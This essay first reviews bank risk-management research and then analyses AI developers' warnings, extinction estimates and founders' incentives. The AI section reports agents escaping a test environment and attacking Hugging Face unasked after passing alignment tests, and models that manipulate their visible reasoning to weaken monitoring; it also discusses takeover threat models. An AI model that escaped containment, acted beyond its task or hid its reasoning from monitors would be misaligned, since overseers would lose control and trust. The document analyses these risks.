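A risk manager with enough authority could restrain both a trader who is knowingly gambling and one who believes house prices will keep rising. Economists have compared many banks, including those that came through the crisis well, to find out whether giving risk managers more authority made banks safer.

### Measuring the strength of a bank's risk managers

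Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2013, used company filings to build a Risk Management Index. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer:

- whether the bank has one;
- whether the officer ranks as an executive;
- whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay.

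The other two parts are whether the board committee that oversees risk has an independent director with experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often that year than the average bank's committee. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six parts with a statistical method that gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together, so they did not have to judge which mattered most.

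They calculated the index for 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They measured a bank's tail risk each year as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days (about 13 days). This measure averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation above the average (ahead of about five-sixths of the others, if scores follow a bell curve) had about 11% less tail risk in those two years. Over the whole period, the same difference in the index was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. That would modestly reduce the average bank's fall on a bad day, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

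The figures for the crisis years are more informative than those for the whole period. A bank that built up large holdings of super senior tranches in 2005 could have had a stable share price until 2007, and so looked safe by this measure.

It is also unclear whether strong risk managers kept banks from investing in mortgage securities. In an earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with high scores held fewer mortgage securities without government backing. When they later controlled more fully for bank size, this link shrank and could have been due to chance.

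### Cautious banks may choose strong risk managers

Risk officers can appear to make banks safer even when they have no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 cautious banks each lose 5% in a crash and 50 aggressive banks each lose 15%. Strong risk officers work at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones, but do not affect losses at any bank. Banks with a strong officer lose an average of 7%, and the rest lose 13%. A researcher who could not observe how cautious each bank was might credit the officers with the whole difference.

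A simple comparison of banks could also understate how useful strong risk officers are, because banks that plan to take large risks need them more and so may be more likely to hire them. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at banks with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rose with the volatility of the share price.

To see which tendency was stronger, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks responded to the financial crisis that began in Russia in 1998. Banks that match their controls to their risks should have strengthened those controls after heavy losses. But the banks whose shares fell most in 1998 did not improve their scores more than other banks, and they had weaker risk functions over the following decade. This suggests that a lasting culture shapes both how much risk a bank takes and how much power it gives its risk managers.

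Ellul and Yerramilli removed the influence of any lasting culture by comparing each bank with itself in different years. A bank still had less tail risk in the year after its score rose. However, this method doesn't rule out the effect of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might hire a powerful risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, and the officer would get credit for the chief executive's caution.

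They tried to deal with this by using the average rise in scores at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own score from 2001 onwards. The predicted score was still linked to the bank's tail risk. That link should reflect the risk function itself, because a change in one bank's attitude to risk could not have caused the rise at the others.

This method also has a weakness. In 1999 Congress lifted some restrictions on what banks could do, and Ellul and Yerramilli thought this change might partly explain why scores rose. If banks of similar size responded by entering the same businesses, their scores could predict each other's risk for reasons unrelated to risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli claimed only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the entire result.

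They also tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately. Higher relative pay before the crisis was associated mainly with better profits during it, while better board oversight was associated with fewer bad loans, less tail risk and higher share returns. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure was clearly linked to tail risk.

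### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the share returns of 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. The chief risk officer sat on the executive board at about one bank in eight. Shares fell by an average of about 38% both at these banks and at the others, so having the officer on the board seems to have made no difference.

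The officer's reporting line seemed to matter a great deal. Aebi and colleagues identified it for 85 of the larger banks. After adjusting for 14 other characteristics, they estimated that share returns were 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported directly to the board, and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Both figures are relative to the remaining banks, which had another arrangement or no chief risk officer. They reasoned that a chief executive who wants growth has little interest in passing on a risk officer's objections.

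But the officer reported to the board at only seven banks and to the chief executive at only six. If the shares of just one of the seven did 70 points better than expected, that group's average would rise by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues also had no equivalent of the method using similar-sized banks, so they could not rule out that the reporting line reflected a bank's existing culture. A chief executive who lets the risk officer report directly to the board may already be unusually cautious.

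Their results suggest that how often a risk committee meets matters more than whether a bank has one. Banks with a committee had worse returns, but returns improved with each extra meeting, and the two estimates cancel out at between six and seven meetings a year. The average committee met about four times a year.

Financial expertise on the board is harder to interpret. The Risk Management Index counts it as a strength when a director on the risk committee has financial experience. Aebi and colleagues found, if anything, worse returns at banks where more of the directors had been executives in banking or insurance. The two studies measure different things, since a risk committee can have one experienced director without the board being full of former bankers. Former bankers might understand the risks better but also share the executives' optimism.

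### Making banks appoint a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, gave economists a better way to separate the effects of risk committees and chief risk officers from those of a bank's culture. The act and its rules required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Banks that lacked these in 2010 presumably added them because of the law, not because they had become more cautious.

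*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. If a committee makes a bank safer, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create one. The study measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but it fell no further at the banks that had to add a committee.

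Only four banks had to appoint a risk officer, compared with 19 that already had one. Risk fell less at those four, and the researchers estimated the difference at 23% of the typical level of risk. However, the shares of banks that already had an officer had become more volatile during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the 23% figure is weak evidence that the new officers made their banks riskier.

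They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should have been alike in most other ways. They found no sudden change in risk at the threshold. They could not run this test for risk officers because only three suitable banks were close to $50 billion. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the version published in 2024, again found no evidence that a committee or an officer affected risk.

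The study included so few banks that it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. It also covers years when regulators were pressing every large bank to take less risk, whereas a risk officer may be most useful in a boom. Balasubramanyan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about banks that set up a committee by choice.

### Risk officers and derivatives

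Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argued that risk officers had encouraged banks to take more risk. They studied how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or a currency. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer made much more use of swaps, credit derivatives and privately traded options, but not of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler.

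One of the researchers' explanations concerns how risk managers saw their job. Banks had valued them during the crises of the 1980s, but they lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and began to present themselves as able to raise profits. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, many were promoted by banks that wanted to show regulators they took risk seriously. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that these officers saw little value for shareholders in keeping a margin for error. If a trading desk with a limit of $100 million normally used $70 million, a cautious officer would be glad of the spare $30 million, but an officer trying to maximise returns would think it wasted.

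Their other explanation is moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to do something questionable after doing something good. In an example from *Licensing via Credentials*, restaurants with dress codes were more likely to turn away a badly dressed Black couple if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason. The earlier refusal apparently reassured staff that they were being fair. Similarly, appointing a risk officer may have reassured a bank's other managers that the bank was being careful, so they paid less attention to their own risk-taking.

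This goes beyond the usual idea of moral licensing, because the executives who appointed the chief risk officer were often not the managers who became less cautious. Those managers may instead have left risk to the officer because it was the officer's job. Data on derivatives cannot distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that trading will grow after the appointment.

It is also uncertain whether the officers caused the growth, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a reason to hire a risk officer first. More derivatives do not always make a bank riskier, since it can use them to offset other risks. The University of Toronto cites JPMorgan as a bank whose credit derivatives grew enormously after it promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. But JPMorgan largely stayed out of mortgage CDOs.

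Dobbin thought that large institutional investors and chief executives with large shareholdings could keep risk officers in check, according to *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's summary of one of his talks. Other studies cast doubt on this. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more at stake in the share price, and Aebi and colleagues found lower returns at banks where large shareholders owned more of the shares.

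### Title and authority

These studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Ellul and Yerramilli counted any executive who oversaw risk across the whole firm, and by 2008 all of their banks had one, so the differences between banks in the crisis had more to do with the officer's rank and pay, and with the board's oversight, than with whether the post existed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested only whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in their title. A powerful risk officer may make a bank safer even if forcing a reluctant bank to create the post achieves nothing. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades by its London office in 2012.

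A risk officer's authority is difficult to measure from company filings. Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from giving the officer a seat on the executive board, although a seat should bring more authority. Nobody reading Lehman's filings could have known how readily its executives would overrule its risk managers.

Risk officers' beliefs matter as much as their authority. An officer needs power to stop executives who are knowingly gambling, but if the executives are sincerely mistaken, the officer also has to see the danger they missed. UBS's risk controllers accepted the AAA ratings on super senior tranches, so giving them more power would not have reduced the bank's holdings. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin describe a worse case, in which officers gained power by promising to help the bank take more risk.

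In later research on boards, Stulz and Tompkins, with two other economists, interviewed bank directors about their risk committees and found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, a committee can still be valuable because its purpose is to help the bank take the risks it intends to take, which may be large. *Risk governance* found that American banks performed better when their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. Lehman also had such a practice, but its executives raised the risk limit whenever it constrained them.

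Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. Before the position became vacant, the bank had already bought most of the long-term bonds that led to its failure when interest rates rose, so the vacancy cannot explain those purchases. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that when the bank's models showed too much interest rate risk, its managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

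## What AI leaders say about the danger

Before 2007 most bank leaders thought their mortgage holdings were safe and told investors so. Several leaders of frontier AI developers say publicly that their technology could end in disaster for humanity, and they continue to build it. If they are sincere, they have not made the bankers' simplest mistake of missing the danger altogether. But their warnings differ widely in what they predict and how soon.

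### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The attack did little economic damage, but nobody had asked the agents to do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the escape as the company's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

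In early September, Altman said that AI developers were "sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He expected that OpenAI could now move only as fast as its progress on safety and alignment allowed. Alignment means getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific a few days later in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He gave no probability of disaster, but he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating it.

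Pachocki thought OpenAI's strongest reason for continuing was that people would need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. OpenAI was also directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this did not make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers as a group. His position resembles that of Charles Prince, who kept Citigroup lending while suggesting that regulators restrain every bank. Unlike Prince, who thought no bank could credibly back away alone, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary.

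On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an economic disaster on the scale of a banking crisis, far short of extinction, but he expected the potential damage to keep growing if safeguards did not improve.

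Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce that danger. Altman and Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, backed his call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). They agreed with his assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026), but that does not commit either of them to his forecast about the botnet.

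### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after leaving OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing what others thought possible, and he gave no probability.

Two of his former colleagues supported him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on overseeing advanced models, wrote that extinction or something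 similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

If Marks is right, the pattern is the reverse of Citigroup's, where Richard Bowen and his manager gave warnings that senior executives may not have heard. But the agreement between colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, employees have a strong reason to adopt their chief executive's attitude to bad news, and this could apply to a worried chief executive as well as an optimistic one. People who were already afraid of AI may also have been more likely to join Anthropic.

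Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was genuine but inadequate for the pressure they were under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He believed researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

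### What the probabilities refer to

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Coxon told the council humanity was more likely than not to lose control of advanced AI "on the current path". His estimate was for loss of control, which he said could end in extinction. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June after it signed a Pentagon contract he opposed, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

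Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, warned the council that AI companies were unusually likely to think they had solved the problem when they had only patched it. He testified that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had received reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to discover what the agents had done. Such scores could give even a developer who fears AI in general false confidence in a particular model, much as AAA ratings reassured UBS's risk controllers.

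Some of the best-known estimates come from journalists' summaries. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Musk's and Amodei's estimates, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives Kokotajlo's.

| Person | Outcome | Probability | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | 10–20% | None given | Shontell |
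| Dario Amodei | "Doom" | 10–25% | None given | Shontell |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Next decade | Axios |
| Alex Turner | AI takeover | About 33% | None given | Gioino |
| Jacob Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI, on the current path | Over 50% | None given | Gioino |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI kills everyone | About 80% | None given | Alexander |

These figures are hard to compare. People could survive a loss of control, and "doom" has no agreed meaning. The time span matters just as much. If the annual risk were constant, a 10% chance over a decade would mean about 1% a year, while a 10% chance over a century would mean about 0.1% a year. A 1% annual risk would add up to about a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Hubinger's estimate could therefore be far more alarming than someone else's 10%, or about the same if that person also expects the danger within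 a decade.

Even the lowest figure in the table is twice the 5% chance that Lehman's analysts gave to a meltdown in house prices, and the outcome would be far worse. But Lehman's analysts also estimated the loss, so a risk manager could have used their figures to work out how much the bank should hold. The figures for AI are personal opinions about something that has never happened, so a developer could not easily use them to set a limit.

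When an interviewer asked Altman whether there was a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not tell the New York council how big the risk was either. These answers may be honest, since there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, but they leave outsiders with no company estimate to check.

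Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, and that he would have no problem defying his investors if he had to pause or stop. Altman accepts in principle that someone who cannot estimate a risk and will not gamble can continue only by showing that each step is safe. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible argument that people can control and monitor it, and the company paused some of its training in 2026. But OpenAI's own staff would normally be the first to judge whether the argument was credible, and they might make the same kind of mistake as UBS staff did when they judged harsher stress scenarios unrealistic.

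### Developers and researchers who are less worried

The people in the table chose to speak publicly, and someone who thinks the danger is slight has less reason to do so. Yann LeCun, a prominent developer who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, as Alexander notes. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Hinton and Bengio now both campaign on AI risk, and Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%.

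LeCun's position is closer to the bankers', because he has money at stake and thinks the danger is small. He may still be right, and he dismissed these fears for years before he started the company. According to The Next Web, other researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they do not think AI is heading for the leap in ability that the warnings assume.

A survey gives a better idea of how common each view is. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that half of the respondents put the chance at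 5% or more.

Respondents to the main question estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could therefore give a high probability while expecting everyone to survive. The question also had no time limit, although another version covered the next 100 years. Hubinger's claim is stronger in both respects because he was talking about all humans dying within ten years.

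Musk, Amodei and Hubinger all seem to be more worried than the typical respondent. If people who profited from AI had convinced themselves it was safe, they should have been less worried than academics. Cheng and colleagues found some sign of such a bias in their study of bankers' homes, but they drew their mortgage staff from a conference list, whereas the AI leaders in the table volunteered their opinions. A survey of ordinary employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would be a closer match to the mortgage sample.

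The survey may also overstate researchers' fears. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to respond. Scientific American objected that the question's framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Grace, who leads the survey, has replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey is because they misunderstand its methods. Even a perfect sample would only show what researchers believed, and building AI systems does not necessarily make someone good at predicting their effects on the world.

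A newer survey, which Alexander cites, polled 1,580 researchers in 2024. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Both surveys predate the models and incidents that alarmed AI leaders in 2026.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have suggested that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Alexander describes three versions of this theory. The first is that a product dangerous enough to cause extinction also sounds capable enough to run a customer's office. The second is that talk of extinction may distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is that companies want the government to decide that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with AI.

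Alexander replied that experts with no large AI company behind them are just as worried, citing the 2024 survey, Hinton and Bengio. He also pointed out that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Alexander also thought the supposed plots would be incredibly foolish.

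The 2013 discussion is good evidence for the same reason as bank research from 2005. Amodei could not have shaped it to suit a company he had not yet founded. Altman also called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. He already had ChatGPT to sell when he warned in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*).

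A leader's long-held belief that AI is dangerous can come to serve his company's interests. Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. An agreement that slowed everyone equally might preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do their safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This commercial interest is a reason to examine his proposed rules closely, even if he is sincere about the danger.

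If the warnings are marketing, executives should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers instead soften their language for the press and express more fear among themselves. Axios journalists, who had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, also found them increasingly frightened. Outsiders can't check who said what in either account. Internal messages would be more reliable evidence, but investigators obtained the equivalent records from Lehman only after it had failed.

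Personal investments reveal less about what AI researchers believe than they did about bankers. A trader who foresaw a housing crash could sell a second home and keep the money, but an AI researcher who expects extinction gains nothing by selling shares, because nobody would be alive to spend the proceeds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% may sensibly keep the shares for the 80% chance that it doesn't happen. Giving up shares in order to speak is stronger evidence of belief. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity was due to vest, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. That is a reason to believe him, but it does not show what the people who stayed believe.

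### Optimism about one's own company

AI leaders may also be sincere about the danger their industry poses but too optimistic about their own part in it. Suppose four companies are equally likely to build the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Each leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% if their own company builds it and 25% if a competitor does, so each puts the total risk at 20% (¼ × 5% + ¾ × 25%). If one company dropped out, its leader would expect the risk to rise to 25%. All four leaders can therefore sincerely warn of a 20% risk and still feel a duty to continue.

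The four leaders can't all be right. If one is right about the competitors, the other three have underestimated the danger from their own companies by a factor of five. If all four companies are equally dangerous, every leader has made that mistake, and no company would make the world safer by continuing to compete.

Amodei explained Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a company that built AI carefully and set an example could make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. He thought the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic's record supported its approach, but he acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Coxon was harsher, saying in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself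 to be the only responsible developer. He also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed to help justify pushing ahead.

A belief like this is easy to hold for the wrong reasons. Like the Berlin investors who risked other people's money, an AI leader may become overly optimistic in order to keep a clear conscience, either by overrating the company's safety work or by exaggerating how reckless its competitors are. Public alarm about AI does not prevent this error and may encourage it, because the more dangerous the competitors seem, the more important it seems to beat them.

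Some of the leaders' statements do not fit this explanation. Pachocki included OpenAI when he wrote that no developer had solved alignment. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan. Such admissions are unusual from people whose companies compete for customers. Nobody at AIG made a comparable admission in August 2007, when Joseph Cassano told investors he could not imagine losing a dollar.

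Leaders could make their optimism easier to test by giving separate estimates of the danger from their own models and from their competitors' models. If every leader rated their own company the safest, outsiders would know that most of them were wrong, and independent evaluators with access to several companies could investigate which ones. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Outsiders can hold him to that only if he says in advance what evidence would convince him. Otherwise he could explain away each incident, as a bank's executives could explain away each breach of a risk limit.

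## Ownership, pay and competition at AI developers

Like the bankers, AI leaders have a financial reason to explain away bad news, and its strength depends on what they own and how their companies pay them. Anthropic has disclosed the most, because an American company must describe its finances before it sells shares to the public. It published its filing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

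### Who controls Anthropic

A company's shareholders normally elect its directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders can choose the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the founders jointly own one share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. Public investors have the other 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company but have no general vote.

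At Lehman, only the shareholders could replace the directors, and the shareholders had profited from the firm's growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as financially disinterested. They could choose a board willing to withdraw a profitable model, and would lose no money if it did so.

Anthropic's trustees would have to recognise a danger before they could act on it, and HBOS's directors had known too little about banking to recognise theirs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees. They are the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve when its officials underestimated the mortgage crisis. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,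 thought the trust looked like a good body for governing a company but not for judging AI safety.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. OpenAI's history suggests that employees' power matters. In November 2023 its directors dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. The staff may have cared more about loyalty to Altman than about money, but they defeated a board that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission before its profits.

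### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so outsiders know less about it. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. The foundation also received about 26% of the company when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it could lose much of its endowment by stopping a profitable project. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he has invested in companies that do business with it. If that is still true, ambition would explain any excessive optimism he has better than pay would. OpenAI's employees do own shares, and current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of them in October 2025.

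Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. The share price also depends on advertising and cloud computing, so a single successful model adds less to their wealth than to an Anthropic founder's. But DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and had failed to get one.

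SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, comes closest to rewarding a gamble. According to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), it awarded Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in the months before its public offering in June 2026. He receives them if the company's market value reaches certain targets and it also achieves goals such as establishing a colony on Mars. An executive whose company is just short of a target has a reason to take a risk that might help reach it, since if the risk fails he loses only an award he was going to miss anyway. Musk also has a reason to be more careful, because his existing stake in SpaceX would lose value if the risk failed.

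### How the founders' wealth differs from a bank bonus

Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.4% of the company, according to calculations from the filing in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, each stake is worth about $20 billion. Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was just under $18 million, and a 1% rise in the share price would add about eleven times that amount to the value of his stake. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) reports that the board promised him and his sister Daniela, the company's president, more shares in 2026. Some of these shares depend on their staying at the company and some on the public offering, and neither condition concerns safety.

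Unlike a UBS trader's bonus, the shares held by Anthropic's founders would lose value if the company's models later did serious damage. That gives the founders more reason than the trader had to consider long-term consequences, but it may not make them careful, since banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse in the crisis.

Anthropic's founders have sold little of their stock so far. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, for about $2 billion. The October filing had named all seven founders as sellers without giving amounts. Even if they had sold all of those shares, that would have been only 1.4% of their combined holding. This is weak evidence of confidence, because insiders usually have to wait some months after an offering before they can sell freely. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’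 AI appetite’* that other staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

People who sell their shares in an AI developer before harm appears keep the money, as people did at the banks. American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover some executive pay after serious accounting errors, but the rule does not cover disasters caused by an AI model.

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares has no parallel at the banks. Dina (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* that they can withdraw it. If a founder keeps the pledge, a 1% rise in the share price brings $40 million for the founder and $160 million for causes the founder has chosen. The founder then has less to gain personally from growth, but still has a reason to want it for the sake of those causes. A founder who plans to spend the money on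 curing diseases may find it even easier than the Berlin investors did to be optimistic about a risk that others bear. The founders would also keep their controlling vote after giving the shares away.

### Who would bear the loss

Lehman's failure wiped out Richard Fuld's remaining shares but left him with more than $500 million from earlier share sales and bonuses. Human extinction would leave an AI founder with nothing, so founders have a much stronger personal reason to avoid extinction than Fuld had to avoid bankruptcy. But almost everyone killed would have had no say in the decision to take that risk.

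An illustration with invented numbers shows how far the shared danger protects them. Suppose a developer can finish a powerful model sooner by skipping some safety work, which adds to the risk that AI kills everyone. Success would bring the founder wealth and fame, and the founder would accept up to a 5% chance of dying for it. Other people would get better medicine and cheaper goods a little sooner, and would accept up to a 0.5% chance of dying for that. If everyone considers only their own interests, their limits are:

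| Person | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| A founder who would survive and keep the money | No limit |
| A founder who would die with everyone else | 5% |
| Everyone else | 0.5% |

If the added risk is 2%, the founder goes ahead, although everyone else would refuse. Because the founder shares the danger, they would refuse a risk above 5%, but they would still accept up to ten times as much risk as other people would. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people, seven of them Anthropic's co-founders, amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

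AI leaders say they are concerned for other people. Such concern would reduce the risk the founder is willing to accept, but it would not correct a mistaken estimate of the actual risk. A founder who adopted the public's limit of 0.5% but wrongly estimated the risk at 0.3% would still go ahead. Mortgage traders had their own savings in houses and still did not notice the danger.

In the second part of his essay on pacing AI, Amodei objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on what developers do. This is a fair objection to the illustration, but the problem remains when the founder decides how much delay to accept in return for better odds. Suppose an extra month of testing cuts the risk from 2% to 1.9%. Everyone on Earth gains equally in safety, while the company bears the commercial cost. The founder may well stop testing when another month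 would still be worthwhile for everyone else.

Founders may also have private, non-financial motives. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer. A seriously ill person might accept a much larger risk for faster medicine than a healthy twenty-year-old would. The 0.5% limit in the illustration is therefore a simplification, since people would disagree about it. At present, the developers choose the level of risk for everyone.

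### Smaller disasters

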